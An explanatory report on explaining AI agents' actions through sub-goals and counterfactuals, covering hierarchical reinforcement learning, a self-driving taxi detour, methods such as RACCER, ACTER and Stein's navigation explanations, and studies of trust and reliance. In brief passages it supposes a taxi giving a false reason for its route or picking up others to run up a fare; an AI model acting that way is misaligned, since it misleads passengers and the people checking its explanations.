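# Explaining an agent's odd behaviour by its sub-goal and by what it would have done under another

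## What it means to explain an action by a sub-goal

To explain an agent's action by its sub-goal is to name the intermediate aim that the action serves. An agent here is a program or robot that repeatedly observes its situation and acts until it finishes a task. Many agents split a long task into parts, and an action that makes sense for one part can look like a mistake to someone who thinks the agent is working on another. The explanation can name only the current part, or it can also state what the agent would have done if it had been working on a different one. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable to people, have proposed both kinds of explanation but have seldom tested the two together.

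### Planning in levels

A household robot that has to post a birthday present needs the present in a closed box, then an address label on the box, then the box at the post office. These are sub-goals, the intermediate aims that an agent adopts on the way to its overall goal. Each breaks down into actions, such as gripping, turning and rolling forward. In hierarchical planning, an upper level chooses the sub-goals and a lower level chooses the actions that reach them.

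The robot stands in the hall with the closed box in its gripper. The front door is on the right, but the robot turns left into the study. Someone watching from the stairs sees an apparently finished parcel moving away from the door and concludes that the robot is lost. But the box has no label yet, and the printer is in the study. The watcher saw the action correctly but inferred the wrong sub-goal. Seeing the left turn couldn't have corrected them, because a lost robot and one going to the printer could both turn left. People readily make such inferences. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that we tend to ascribe intentions to autonomous agents much as we do to other humans.

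The same picture has a compact formal version. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, the agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the current sub-goal as input. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) describes a typical arrangement with two policies: every so many steps the upper one selects a sub-goal, and in between the lower one picks each action from the state and the sub-goal together. Writing H for the upper policy, L for the lower, s for the state, g for the sub-goal and a for the action:

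g = H(s), and a = L(s, g)

The watcher on the stairs sees a and most of s, but never g.

Agents differ in what fills the upper level of the hierarchy. *Multi-agent Embodied AI* (2025), a survey of agents that act in physical surroundings, describes systems in which a large language model receives the task and a list of available skills and writes the plan. BDI agents, which programmers build from explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (plans the agent has committed to), keep the hierarchy in a goal-plan tree, whose inner nodes are goals and sub-goals and leaves are actions. Researchers can look up the sub-goal in designs like these. An agent with a single learned policy may behave as if it had sub-goals but store none, so someone has to decide what they are. Gyevnar and Towers point out that the field has no agreed definition of a sub-goal, and they know of no objective method for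 finding an agent's "true" one. Researchers may have to label the states by hand.

### Four statements about one action

Someone could tell the watcher any of four things about the left turn.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it asks the listener to imagine |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the sub-goal | The robot is getting the box labelled. | Nothing |
| Sub-goal counterfactual | Had it been taking the box to the post office, it would have turned right. | The same hall and the same box, but another sub-goal |
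| Contrastive explanation | It went to the study rather than the front door because the box has no label. | The expected action, as a point of comparison |
| World counterfactual | Had the box carried a label, it would have gone to the front door. | A different state of the world |

The sub-goal counterfactual describes what the agent would have done in the same state had it pursued a different sub-goal. In the notation above, it is L(s, g′), where g′ replaces g. It gives the watcher evidence that the robot can find the front door, which the name of the sub-goal alone does not. The question can also be reversed. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a taxi on a puzzling detour. They start from the action the user expected and ask under which alternative goal the agent would have chosen it. Answering that means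 searching through sub-goals until one yields the expected action.

A world counterfactual replaces s with s′, which can affect both levels at once because the upper policy may choose a new sub-goal in the new state. The action is then L(s′, H(s′)). If the label had already been on the box, the robot would have had a different sub-goal. But if a delivery van takes a side street and its software reports "had the road been clear, the van would have gone straight on", the van's sub-goal is the same in both worlds. Both counterfactuals have the same grammar, so a listener cannot tell from a world counterfactual alone whether the agent's sub-goal would have been different.

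A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" by giving only the reasons that separate the two. The alternative the questioner has in mind is the foil. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) takes its criterion from the philosopher Peter Lipton: the answer must cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of relevant philosophy and psychology, gives an example. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed. It doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would account for either. Similarly, "the present has to be sent" is a true reason for the robot's left turn, but it doesn't explain why the robot didn't turn right, because it would have been equally true of a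 right turn. The reason that does separate the two turns may well be a sub-goal, so the categories in the table overlap.

According to Miller, people ask about events they find unexpected, and the foil is what they expected instead. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, gathered some evidence for this from automated planning. They showed 15 people animations of three plans, one of them a family crossing a river by boat, and collected 168 questions. By their count, 151 of these (89.9%) were contrastive why-questions about particular decisions, though I would treat that figure with some caution.

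In 75 of the 151 questions, the foil was the agent not taking the action. Miller, following Lipton, argues that answering "why P rather than not-P?" requires giving every cause of P, so such a foil doesn't narrow down which causes to give. Only 35 questions contrasted one action with another. None of the seven question types in the researchers' list mentions a sub-goal. People ask about actions, so whoever answers has to work out which sub-goal the person asking had assumed.

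The literature uses "contrastive" and "counterfactual" in incompatible ways. Miller reserves "counterfactual" for an imagined change in a cause and calls the outcome that the questioner expected the "foil". *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that authors often conflate the two kinds of explanation, and reserves "counterfactual" for a statement of which changes to the input would have produced the foil. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) treats counterfactuals as one kind of contrastive explanation. Krarup and colleagues use "contrastive explanation" to mean a comparison between the original plan and a second one that the planner builds to satisfy the foil. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes the terms by the type of question: a contrastive question asks why the agent did something, while a counterfactual question is a hypothetical about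 something it did not do.

From here on, "contrastive" describes an answer that gives only the reasons separating the fact from the foil, and "counterfactual" describes a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. For each counterfactual, this report states whether the sub-goal or the world is changed, whatever term the original paper uses.

### Understanding, trust and reliance

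We can tell whether someone understands an agent by what they can predict about it. Gyevnar and Towers recommend asking questions that have right answers: what the agent will do next, what its overall goal is, which sub-goal it will pursue, and what change in the state would make it act otherwise. Experimenters often ask people to rate their own understanding instead, but this only measures how well people think they understand. If the explanation has just named the sub-goal, though, a question about the sub-goal tests memory. A harder and more useful test would be to put the robot in a new room, tell people its sub-goal, and ask them which action it will take.

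Trust is a person's stated confidence in the agent, and researchers measure it with rating scales. Reliance is whether the person acts on what the agent does or advises. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022) argues that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and that measures of one can't replace measures of the other. One behavioural measure is the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the system's. Someone who guesses a price of 100, receives the advice 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. When the advice is either right or wrong, experimenters count how often people accept or reject it.

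*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that did such counting. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, rejecting right advice is under-reliance, and appropriate reliance avoids both. Twenty of the experiments had people decide both before and after the advice. Without the first answer, nobody can tell whether a person followed the advice or already agreed with it.

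Calibrated trust is high when the agent is right and low when it is wrong. Measuring it requires cases of both kinds, because calibrated trust and blind trust look the same in an experiment where the agent never errs.

This is why a rise in trust is not by itself a success. Suppose the robot's advice is right in six cases out of ten. A wary user accepts five of the six good suggestions and rejects three of the four bad ones, and so decides correctly eight times. After a run of smooth explanations, the same user gives the robot a higher trust rating and accepts all ten suggestions, and so decides correctly only six times.

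Explainability and trust are also not very closely correlated. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability in AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. They call this moderate, but it accounts for less than 4% of the variation in trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by survey or questionnaire, and the pooled figure does not show whether the trust was deserved. An earlier survey, *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), found several experiments in which people's self-reports did not match their behaviour. Raees and Papangelis still find that one cannot tell from ratings of trust and confidence whether people rely on a system appropriately.

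Miller suggests that if an explanation is meant to win trust, a convincing but less likely story may work better than the true cause. But according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), the person asking wants to understand how the system reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct.

### Faithful explanations

A faithful explanation cites what actually produced the behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They were writing about language-processing models, and they worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. For instance, a judge might take such an explanation as the real basis of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

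An explanation can help users perform better without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better because the highlights would help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but the highlighted words would have played no part in the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also do not expect any explanation to be faithful in every case, and would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem that researchers test indirectly, with conclusions that can vary across tasks and models.

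An agent with an explicit sub-goal is easier to explain than most. The sub-goal named in the explanation is faithful if it matches the g that the lower policy received. The counterfactual needs a separate check, which is to run the lower policy from the same state with g′ in place of g and see whether it takes the predicted action. An explanation can pass the first check and fail the second, for example if the lower policy never learned to pursue g′ from that state. An explanation that a language model writes after the event is not guaranteed to pass either check, even if it is fluent. Correctly identifying g also doesn't explain why the upper level chose it, which matters when the upper level is itself a neural network.

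## A taxi that takes the longer route

A self-driving taxi leaves the direct road to a passenger's destination for a longer one, and the passenger begins to suspect that it is lost or trying to trick them. Gajcin and Dusparic use this example to introduce counterfactuals about goals in a review they posted as a preprint in 2022 and later published in *ACM Computing Surveys*. Their taxi has two kinds of sub-goal, picking passengers up and taking them to their destinations, and it has turned off to pick up somebody else. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest that the taxi should tell the passenger this and say that it would have taken the shorter route if its sub-goal had been to take them to their destination.

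That reply contains both the sub-goal and the sub-goal counterfactual. The taxi is hypothetical, so nobody has tested its explanation on passengers.

### Five possible causes of one detour

Counterfactual explanations came to reinforcement learning from supervised learning, where a model learns from examples to label its inputs. In supervised learning, they describe how a different input would have changed the output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, for example, the explanation might be that the model would have approved it if the applicant's income had been higher. The first methods for reinforcement learning did the same, with the agent's state as the input and its action as the output. One of them, GANterfactual-RL by Tobias Huber and colleagues, alters a state, such as a video game frame, to produce a similar one in which the agent would have acted differently.

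Gajcin and Dusparic object that an agent's action can depend on more than the features of the current state. They take five causes of behaviour (perception, goals, disposition, events and expectations) from a causal framework by Richard Dazeley and colleagues. Any of these could produce the taxi's detour. In the table below, the sentences about the goal and the event follow their examples, and the other three are invented.

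| Cause | What the counterfactual changes | A version for the taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The features of the state | Had it been one street further north, it would have gone straight on. |
| Goal | The goal that the agent is pursuing | Had it been delivering the passenger aboard, it would have taken the shorter route. |
| Disposition | Which of several competing objectives the agent prefers | Had it preferred speed to saving energy, it would have taken the main road. |
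| Event | Something outside the agent's control | Had the shorter road been open, it would have taken it. |
| Expectation | A social, legal or ethical rule | Had there been no rule against driving past the school at this hour, it would have gone straight on. |

They also allow an explanation to be about a single action, a plan (a whole sequence of actions) or the entire policy, and their table crosses these three with the five causes to give fifteen kinds of counterfactual. The taxi's reply is about a plan, because a route consists of many turns. They expect non-experts to prefer explanations at this level. A passenger may well ask why the car took one road rather than another, but is unlikely to ask why it changed its steering angle slightly.

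If the taxi's software gave a closed road as the reason for the longer route when the real reason was a pick-up, the passenger couldn't tell from the back seat that the explanation was false. Someone has to check the explanation against the agent itself.

### Rerunning the agent with another sub-goal

The review raises the question about goals but gives no procedure for answering it. For an agent with a goal-conditioned policy, the same rerun that checks whether a sub-goal counterfactual is faithful can also generate the counterfactual. As before, L is the lower policy, s is the state, g is the sub-goal the agent was pursuing, and a is the action it took.

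1. Save the state s, together with any memory that the policy carries over from earlier steps.
2. Run L(s, g) and confirm that it gives a. If it doesn't, the saved copy is incomplete.
3. Replace g with another sub-goal g′, leave everything else alone, and run the lower policy again.
4. Compare L(s, g′) with a. If the two actions are the same, the difference between g and g′ does not explain the action.

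This is enough for a claim about one turn. A claim about a route needs a simulator in which the lower policy can drive all the way to the destination. The upper policy has to stay switched off during the drive, or it would choose the pick-up again at its next decision and the simulated taxi would turn round. If the traffic or the policy involves chance, one run isn't enough, and the explanation should reflect how often the taxi takes the shorter route.

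The procedure depends on the sub-goal being a separate input. When it isn't, Gajcin and Dusparic explain, counterfactuals are hard to find. In supervised learning, one can search the training data for them, and the nearest equivalent in reinforcement learning is to run the agent and collect the states it visits. That works for explanations that change the state. But if the agent always pursues sub-goal A in state s, its record is unlikely to show what it does there under sub-goal B. They leave open where to search instead.

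A goal-conditioned policy can produce actions for a combination of state and sub-goal that never occurred in training, even if it has not learned to handle that combination. If the upper policy always sent the taxi left at a certain junction during training, the lower policy might be bad at going straight on from there. The rerun would still correctly show what this agent would have done, but the taxi might not take the shorter route.

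There are two questions that one can put to such an agent:

Forward: given g′, what is L(s, g′)?

Inverse: given a′, for which g′ does L(s, g′) = a′?

Answering the forward question takes one run, while the inverse question, which is the one in the review, can take many. The explainer can try every sub-goal if there are only a handful, but it needs a search method if any address in a city could be the destination. Gajcin and Dusparic note that goals are often discrete categories, which most of the leading search methods from supervised learning do not support.

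### A junction with numbers

In an invented example, a taxi carrying passenger A is at a junction. A's destination is 4 km straight ahead. Passenger B is waiting 1 km down the road to the left and wants to go 1 km beyond A's destination. The only way from B to A's destination is back through the junction, a distance of 5 km. The taxi turns left.

The taxi's sub-goal is "collect B". When the lower policy is rerun from the junction with the sub-goal "deliver A" instead, the taxi goes straight on and A arrives after 4 km. This answers the forward question and supports the claim that the taxi would have gone straight on if it had been delivering A.

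The inverse question is which sub-goal would have sent the taxi straight on. "Deliver A" would have, but so would any other errand in that direction, such as "recharge" if there is a charging station 2 km ahead on the same road. "Had the taxi been going to recharge, it would have gone straight on" is then true but doesn't help A, who never supposed that it was going to recharge. The useful answer is the sub-goal that A had assumed, and the policy contains no information about that. Here it is easy to guess, since A presumably wants to arrive.

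The usual criteria for choosing between counterfactuals don't settle which alternative sub-goal to use either. One of them, proximity, favours the alternative closest to what really happened. Gajcin and Dusparic want to extend it to goals but leave open how to measure the distance between two goals. Even with a good measure, the sub-goal closest to "collect B" need not be the one A had in mind. The inverse question can also have no answer, as when A expected a U-turn but none of the taxi's sub-goals leads to one.

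The distances also show how much the explanation leaves out.

| | Collect B first | Deliver A first |
|---|---|---|
| Distance A rides from the junction | 6 km | 4 km |
| Distance the taxi drives before reaching B | 1 km | 9 km |
| Distance the taxi drives in all | 7 km | 15 km |

Collecting B first saves the taxi 8 km and adds 2 km to A's trip, but the counterfactual leaves this out. It explains why the taxi turned left given that it was collecting B. The rerun doesn't use the upper policy, which chose to collect B first, so A could accept the explanation and still ask why B came first.

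Gajcin and Dusparic go further and write that the passenger can be reassured that the taxi is following "the best course of action". This doesn't follow from the counterfactual. Collecting B first is best if the aim is to keep the taxi's total distance down, but it is the worse of the two options for A.

### Methods that change the state or the actions

Several counterfactual methods have appeared since the review, most from the same group in Dublin. The junction is a convenient example for comparing them, because each would give passenger A a different explanation.

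Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, start from the problem that two states can look alike and yet be many moves apart. Their method takes the current state and the action that the user expected. It then looks for a short series of actions leading to a state in which the same policy would choose the expected action. It gives each series a score, where lower is better:

loss = αR + βF + γS

R is the number of actions in the series. F is low when the agent would be likely to take those actions. S is low when the agent is likely to choose the expected action on arrival, despite any chance events along the way. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term. The method grows a tree of possible futures from the current state, discards the states in which the agent would not choose the expected action, and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

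At the junction, RACCER might give A the explanation that the taxi will go straight on once it has collected B and come back. This is true, and A might welcome it, but it describes a later state, in which the upper policy has switched to another sub-goal. A has to work out that picking up B caused the change. The explanation doesn't show what the taxi would do now if it were delivering A.

The F term would even count against a sub-goal counterfactual. Gajcin and Dusparic justify the term with an agent that can pick up either a red or a blue key to open a door. If the agent prefers the blue key, they argue, it would be misleading to explain that it would have gone to the door had it first picked up the red one. This makes sense when the aim is to describe the agent's usual behaviour, but a sub-goal counterfactual describes something the agent was not going to do. While the taxi's sub-goal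 is "collect B", driving straight on is an unlikely action, so F penalises it.

*ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, looks back at an agent's last few actions for changes that would have prevented a failure. The changes should be few, small and recent, and should still work if chance events turn out differently. The method returns several alternatives where it can, so that a user who dislikes slowing down can see that changing lanes would also have worked. In a simulated highway task, the agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs. ACTER found a way to avoid the crash in 89% of these, compared with 53% for the best of five simpler methods.

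For passenger A, the failure would be the 6 km ride. If accepting bookings is one of the taxi's actions, ACTER could report that A would have ridden only 4 km had the taxi declined B's booking two minutes earlier. This counterfactual changes the taxi's actions before the junction, whereas the sub-goal counterfactual keeps those actions and changes the sub-goal. ACTER's replacement actions need not be ones the agent would have chosen, so the result shows what could have happened rather than what this agent would have done.

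Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to actions that vary by degree, such as a dose of insulin. They look for the smallest change to a series of actions that would have raised the total reward. In their illustration, an hour of blood-glucose control earns a reward of 12.8, and slightly different doses would have earned 13.7. They distinguish their search for actions that lead to better outcomes from the 2022 review's question about a different goal.

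Their method changes the agent's actions but keeps its reward, the measure of its success, the same. If the taxi's reward depends on driving as little as possible, then 7 km is already the better result, so the method would find no improvement and A would still be puzzled. Methods that look for failures or missed rewards are a poor fit for an action that only looks wrong.

In her doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin (2025) adds two faster versions of RACCER. One searches forward from the current state, and the other rewrites the agent's recent actions. She tested both on a simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme, in which an agent with 250 possible actions moves bikes between five stations. Both versions found a counterfactual for every decision, but every counterfactual was five actions away, the furthest the search allowed,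 and scored zero for the certainty of the outcome.

The newest work, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026), presents EARL, a software library for systems that adjust their own behaviour as conditions change. It includes GANterfactual-RL and the three versions of RACCER. On 100 states from the bike-sharing simulation, all four methods produced an explanation 99% of the time. The RACCER versions took between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, which is a long wait for a taxi passenger. The test accepted any state in which the agent would have done something else, without specifying a particular action as the foil, so the results can't show how well the methods answer contrastive questions.

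None of these methods holds the state fixed and varies the sub-goal. The ACTER paper describes RACCER as exploring the agent's "future goals", but RACCER searches only through states. The goal row of the 2022 table is still a proposal in this line of work.

### Whether the passenger would be reassured

The passenger in the example suspects that the taxi is lost or dishonest. If a rerun confirms the counterfactual, it is good evidence that the taxi is not lost, as with the robot in the hall. It doesn't show that the taxi is honest, because a taxi that collected other people to run up A's fare would pass the same check. A passenger who believed they had booked a private ride might trust the taxi less after hearing the explanation.

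Gajcin and Dusparic argue that the explanation would reassure the passenger, but they don't report testing this. The closest evidence comes from experiments with counterfactuals that change something other than the goal.

In the user study of ACTER, Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 60 people and showed them ten car crashes with explanations. One group learned which past action could have been different and what the agent should have done instead. The other group learned only which action could have been different. Everyone then watched new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change, and how.

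The full counterfactual made almost no difference to performance. The group that received it chose the right action in 42.59% of cases, compared with 42.22% for the other group, and found a way to prevent the crash in 17.03% of cases, compared with 18.5%. But participants who received it were significantly more confident that they understood the agent (p = 0.0342). They also rated the explanations as more useful, detailed and actionable, but not as significantly more trustworthy (p = 0.1115).

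Gajcin and Dusparic call the possibility of false confidence worrying. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks. They tested eight ratings with one-tailed tests, and none of the p-values is below 0.00625, the threshold under a strict correction for eight tests. The lack of improvement in performance is harder to dismiss. If the taxi's explanation worked in the same way, passengers would feel they understood the taxi without being any better at predicting what it would do.

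Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) found much larger benefits in a later experiment, reported in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. Their agent had a world model, a network that predicts how the agent's surroundings will change when it acts. They added a second network, trained on the same experience in reverse order. The user names the action they had expected, and the first network predicts the state it would have led to. The second works backwards from that state to an earlier one in which the agent would have chosen that action. The user sees the earlier state as a picture. At the junction, it might show the same streets with no passenger waiting on the left, and A would have to infer why that mattered.

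Agents tried to make coffee in a game-like world with odd recipes, some of which included lava. Singh and colleagues deliberately trained the agents so narrowly that any change to the kitchen would disrupt their behaviour, then removed, moved or blocked an object. All 70 participants watched videos of the failures and saw four snapshots from each. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw a picture of what the agent had expected next to each snapshot, while the 33 in the control group did not. Participants had to identify the cause of each failure by choosing the right object and the right description of what had happened to it from 16 combinations.

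The treatment group was right 64.86% of the time and the control group 26.52%. The gap appeared in all four scenarios, though the treatment group was right only 27.03% of the time when the missing object was one the recipe didn't need. The explanations did not slow people down, and those who received them reported less mental effort.

The two studies tested different things, which may explain why one counterfactual helped so much and the other not at all. People in the coffee study had the explanation in front of them when they answered. Each picture showed the kitchen as the agent expected it, so they could find the cause by comparing the picture with the snapshot beside it. People in the ACTER study had to apply what they had learned to crashes that came without explanations. The ACTER control group also knew which action mattered in the training examples, whereas the coffee study's control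 group received no explanation.

Singh and colleagues also measured trust with an eight-question survey and found it significantly higher in the treatment group (p ≈ 0.034). This is the result closest to the claim about the taxi, but it is weak evidence for that claim. The counterfactuals changed the world but not the agent's task. The agents failed in every scenario, so the survey could not measure calibrated trust, and participants never had to decide whether to rely on an agent. They may also have been rating the error report rather than the agent, because the only survey question the paper quotes is about being wary of "the tool".

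A proper trial of the taxi's explanation would include some rides where the taxi really has a pick-up to make and others where it is lost. It would also ask passengers to decide something, such as whether to stay in the car.

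## A search robot that passes the nearest opening

The taxi's explanation did not cover why the upper policy chose to collect B first. A robot searching an unfamiliar building raises the same question in a simpler form, because each of its sub-goals is a place to look and only the distance it travels matters. If it passes a nearby doorway and heads for a corridor at the far end, someone following it may wonder why it skipped the doorway.

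*Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) presents a planner that can explain why a robot passes the nearest opening. Its counterfactuals describe what the robot would have had to believe to choose that opening instead.

### How the robot chooses where to look

The robot knows the coordinates of its target but not the way there. It maps the space it can see, and its planner assumes that this part of the map is perfect. A frontier is a boundary on the map between open floor and unseen space. Each frontier gives the robot a possible sub-goal, which is to go there and explore what lies beyond. The planner assumes that the robot will then either find a route to the target or find a dead end and turn back.

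A neural network estimates three quantities for each frontier from a panoramic photograph and the positions of the target and the frontier:

- P, the chance that the frontier leads to the target
- R, the cost of getting from the frontier to the target if it does
- E, the cost of exploring beyond the frontier in vain if it doesn't

The costs are distances. With g for the frontier and b for the robot's current belief about the building, Stein's formula for the expected cost of trying g first is:

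Q(b, g) = D(b, g) + P(g) R(g) + (1 − P(g)) [E(g) + min Q(b′, g′)]

D is the distance to the frontier across known floor. The last term applies if g is a dead end, where b′ is the robot's belief after learning this and the minimum is the cost of the best remaining frontier g′. Because Q appears again inside the brackets, the formula gives the cost of searching a whole sequence of frontiers.

The upper level picks the frontier with the lowest Q, and the lower level drives a short way towards it. The robot then updates its map and repeats the calculation, perhaps thousands of times on one trip. So the choice of sub-goal is arithmetic that people can inspect, although the network that supplies the numbers remains opaque.

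### Two openings

In an invented example, the robot chooses between two openings. The near one is 5 metres away and leads to the target with probability p. If it does, the robot has another 20 metres to go. If it is a dead end, the robot travels 10 metres finding this out and 60 more getting back out and reaching the target through the far opening. The far opening is certain to lead to the target, and the route through it is 50 metres long from the start.

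Near opening first: 5 + 20p + (1 − p)(10 + 60) = 75 − 50p

Far opening first: 50

The near opening is better only if p is above 0.5. The network estimates p at 0.3, which gives an expected travel distance of 60 metres, so the robot goes to the far opening. The explanation would be: "The robot passed the near opening because it estimated only a 30% chance that it leads to the target. Had the estimate been above 50%, it would have tried the near opening first."

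This counterfactual changes one of the robot's estimates, which in turn changes its choice of sub-goal. It is closer to a world counterfactual than to a sub-goal counterfactual, though it changes the world only in the robot's calculations. If the person following the robot knows that the near opening is a shortcut, they can now see that the 30% estimate is the problem. Rerunning the lower policy, as in the taxi example, would only have shown that the robot can drive through the near opening.

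Other changes could also make the robot choose the near opening. Moving the target closer to that opening wouldn't be enough, because even with the target right behind it, trying it first would take 54 metres when p is 0.3. Removing the distance added by a failed search wouldn't be enough either, since the total would still be 53 metres. But the robot would choose the near opening if the far route were 34 metres longer, or if it were 13 metres longer and p were 0.4. An explainer needs some way of choosing among these changes.

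### Changing the estimates until the choice flips

Stein's method starts with the frontier that the person expected, which we can call h. It computes how much more h would cost than the frontier g that the robot chose:

ΔQ = Q(b, h) − Q(b, g)

In the example, ΔQ is 60 − 50 = 10. The method then adjusts the neural network's weights by gradient descent, a series of small steps in the direction that reduces ΔQ fastest. When ΔQ falls below zero, the planner would choose h. The explanation consists of the differences between the estimates before and after this adjustment.

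With three estimates per frontier, a robot facing ten frontiers would have thirty changes to report. The method ranks the estimates by how much they contribute to the fall in ΔQ and keeps only the top few (four in the main experiments). It blocks the contributions of the others during the descent, then puts the remaining changes into sentence templates.

A blog post by Stein (2021) with the same title as the paper gives an example from a simulated maze. A green path on the floor marks the way to the target, but a badly trained robot heads for a different opening. Asked why it didn't follow the green path, it reports four changes:

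| Estimate | Value when the robot chose | Value at which it would follow the green path |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the wrong opening leads to the target | 98% | 36% |
| Cost of reaching the target through the wrong opening | 5.7 m | 6.0 m |
| Chance that the green path leads to the target | 86% | 94% |
| Cost of reaching the target along the green path | 6.0 m | 5.8 m |

The first row is the obvious error. The two changes in cost are so small that a listener could do without them, and Stein acknowledges that people might find the explanations easier to read without exact numbers.

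Stein describes the explanations as accurate by construction because the method uses the same network and formula that produced the choice. However, all the estimates depend on the same network weights, so adjusting the network to change the four estimates in the explanation also shifts the ones it omits. The guarantee is that the robot would change course if someone adjusted the network until those four reached the stated values. A listener will probably think the four changes would be enough with everything else held fixed. That is a different claim, which one could check by putting the four new values into the formula and leaving the other estimates alone.

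A faithful report of the network's estimate can also mislead people about the building. Stein warns that the network may learn to give artificially high chances because this stops the robot from missing possible routes. The 98% would then have driven the decision but overstated the odds. The explanation also doesn't show what in the photograph led the network to that number.

### Correcting the robot

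Stein tested the method entirely in simulation, without human participants. The experiments measured whether the explanations contain enough information to improve the robot's choices.

The first test used the explanation procedure to train the robot. An oracle, a program that can see the whole map, picked the frontier on the shortest route to the target. Each training step was one step of the explanation procedure, with the oracle's choice as the foil. If these steps carried no useful information, a robot trained on them should navigate badly.

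Stein compared the resulting planners with two others on 1,000 trips in the maze with the green path and 1,000 in an environment based on floor plans of more than a hundred university buildings, with added clutter. The table gives the average distance travelled.

| Planner | Maze | University buildings |
|---|---|---|
| No learning; treats all unseen space as open | 19.45 | 46.70 |
| Learned, without explanation steps | 19.17 | 44.34 |
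| Learned, with explanation steps on all estimates | 14.94 | 43.52 |
| Learned, with explanation steps on four estimates | 14.94 | 42.46 |

The large gain in the maze comes partly from the experiment's design. Ordinary training on labelled examples already works well there, so Stein reduced its weight by a factor of 40 for all the learned planners to make the effect of the explanation steps easier to see. The university buildings are a fairer test. There, the planner trained on four estimates travelled 9.1% less than the one without learning and about 4% less than the one trained without explanation steps. Stein trained each planner only once, with one random seed, so chance could explain part of such a small difference.

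The second test used single explanations to correct the robot mid-trip. Stein took the 50 trips through university buildings on which the robot had done worst compared with the planner without learning. On each trip, the method generated one explanation at the start of the longest stretch in which the robot disagreed with the oracle, again with the oracle's choice as the foil. The robot kept the altered network for the rest of the trip.

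When the explanation used four estimates, the correction succeeded on 37 of the 50 trips and the average distance fell from 124.24 to 93.77. When it used all of them, the correction succeeded on 43 trips and the average fell to 92.81. In some of the failures the gradient became too small to change the choice, and in others the method produced impossible values, such as negative costs. Even with the corrections, the robot travelled further on these trips than it did using the planner without learning, which averaged 85.05.

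These corrections amount to brief retraining on the right answer. They show that the change to the network was useful, but the robot would have improved just as much if nobody had read the sentence describing that change. In real use, a person without a complete map would replace the oracle and would have to decide from the explanation whether to accept the change. Stein left that experiment to future work. The blog post also suggests that explaining a good choice would reassure people that the robot's predictions are sound, but this is untested, as is the claim about the taxi passenger.

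Another weakness of the planner is that it assumes buildings have no loops, though many real ones do. It also assumes that exploring beyond a frontier reveals everything in that part of the building. If the two openings in the example led into the same corridor, finding one route blocked could change the prospects of the other, but the formula doesn't account for this. Stein warns that both the navigation and the explanations may be poor where these assumptions fail.

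### Forcing the alternative and planning again

Someone who asks why the robot passed the near opening may want to know how much worse a plan that went there would have been. A method that Krarup and colleagues published in 2021 answers such questions. When the user asks "why A rather than B?", their software adds B to the planning problem as a constraint and has the same planner solve it again. The user can then compare the two plans and, if still unsatisfied, add another constraint.

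The running example is a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets between six shelves connected in a ring. Jerry has to take a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6, and the user doubts that it should travel from shelf 4 to shelf 5. The planner has to find a plan without that move. If Jerry still carries the pallet, the only other way round the ring takes 16 units of time instead of 9, which is a good reason for the original route. The comparison can also show that the user was right to object, either because the planner missed a better plan or because the user has a preference that nobody included in the problem.

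For the two openings, the constraint would be that the robot must try the near one first. The new plan has an expected distance of 60 metres, compared with 50 for the original. The constraint changes the robot's sub-goal and keeps its estimates, so this explanation is closer to a sub-goal counterfactual than Stein's. It also includes the expected distance under the alternative, while the taxi's explanation gave no comparable figure. But it does not reveal the estimate of 30%, so a person who knows that the near opening is a shortcut would learn that the robot expects that route to be longer, but not where the robot went wrong.

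The approach also requires the user and the planner to share names for actions and objects. A user can ask for the near opening only if it exists in the planner's vocabulary. Stein's planner includes it because choosing a frontier is a high-level action. In a planner whose only actions are small movements, the user would have to express "try the near opening first" as a constraint on those movements.

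### How people explain why a plan is worse

People who compare two costs may ask why one is higher. Krarup, Coles and colleagues, in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), studied how people answer this question. They distinguish between descriptive answers, which state how two plans differ, and causal answers, which give a reason for the difference. Suppose a user asks why a delivery plan uses truck 1 instead of truck 2. "Truck 2 has to take a longer route" is a descriptive answer. A causal answer would be that truck 2 exceeds the weight limit of a bridge on the short route.

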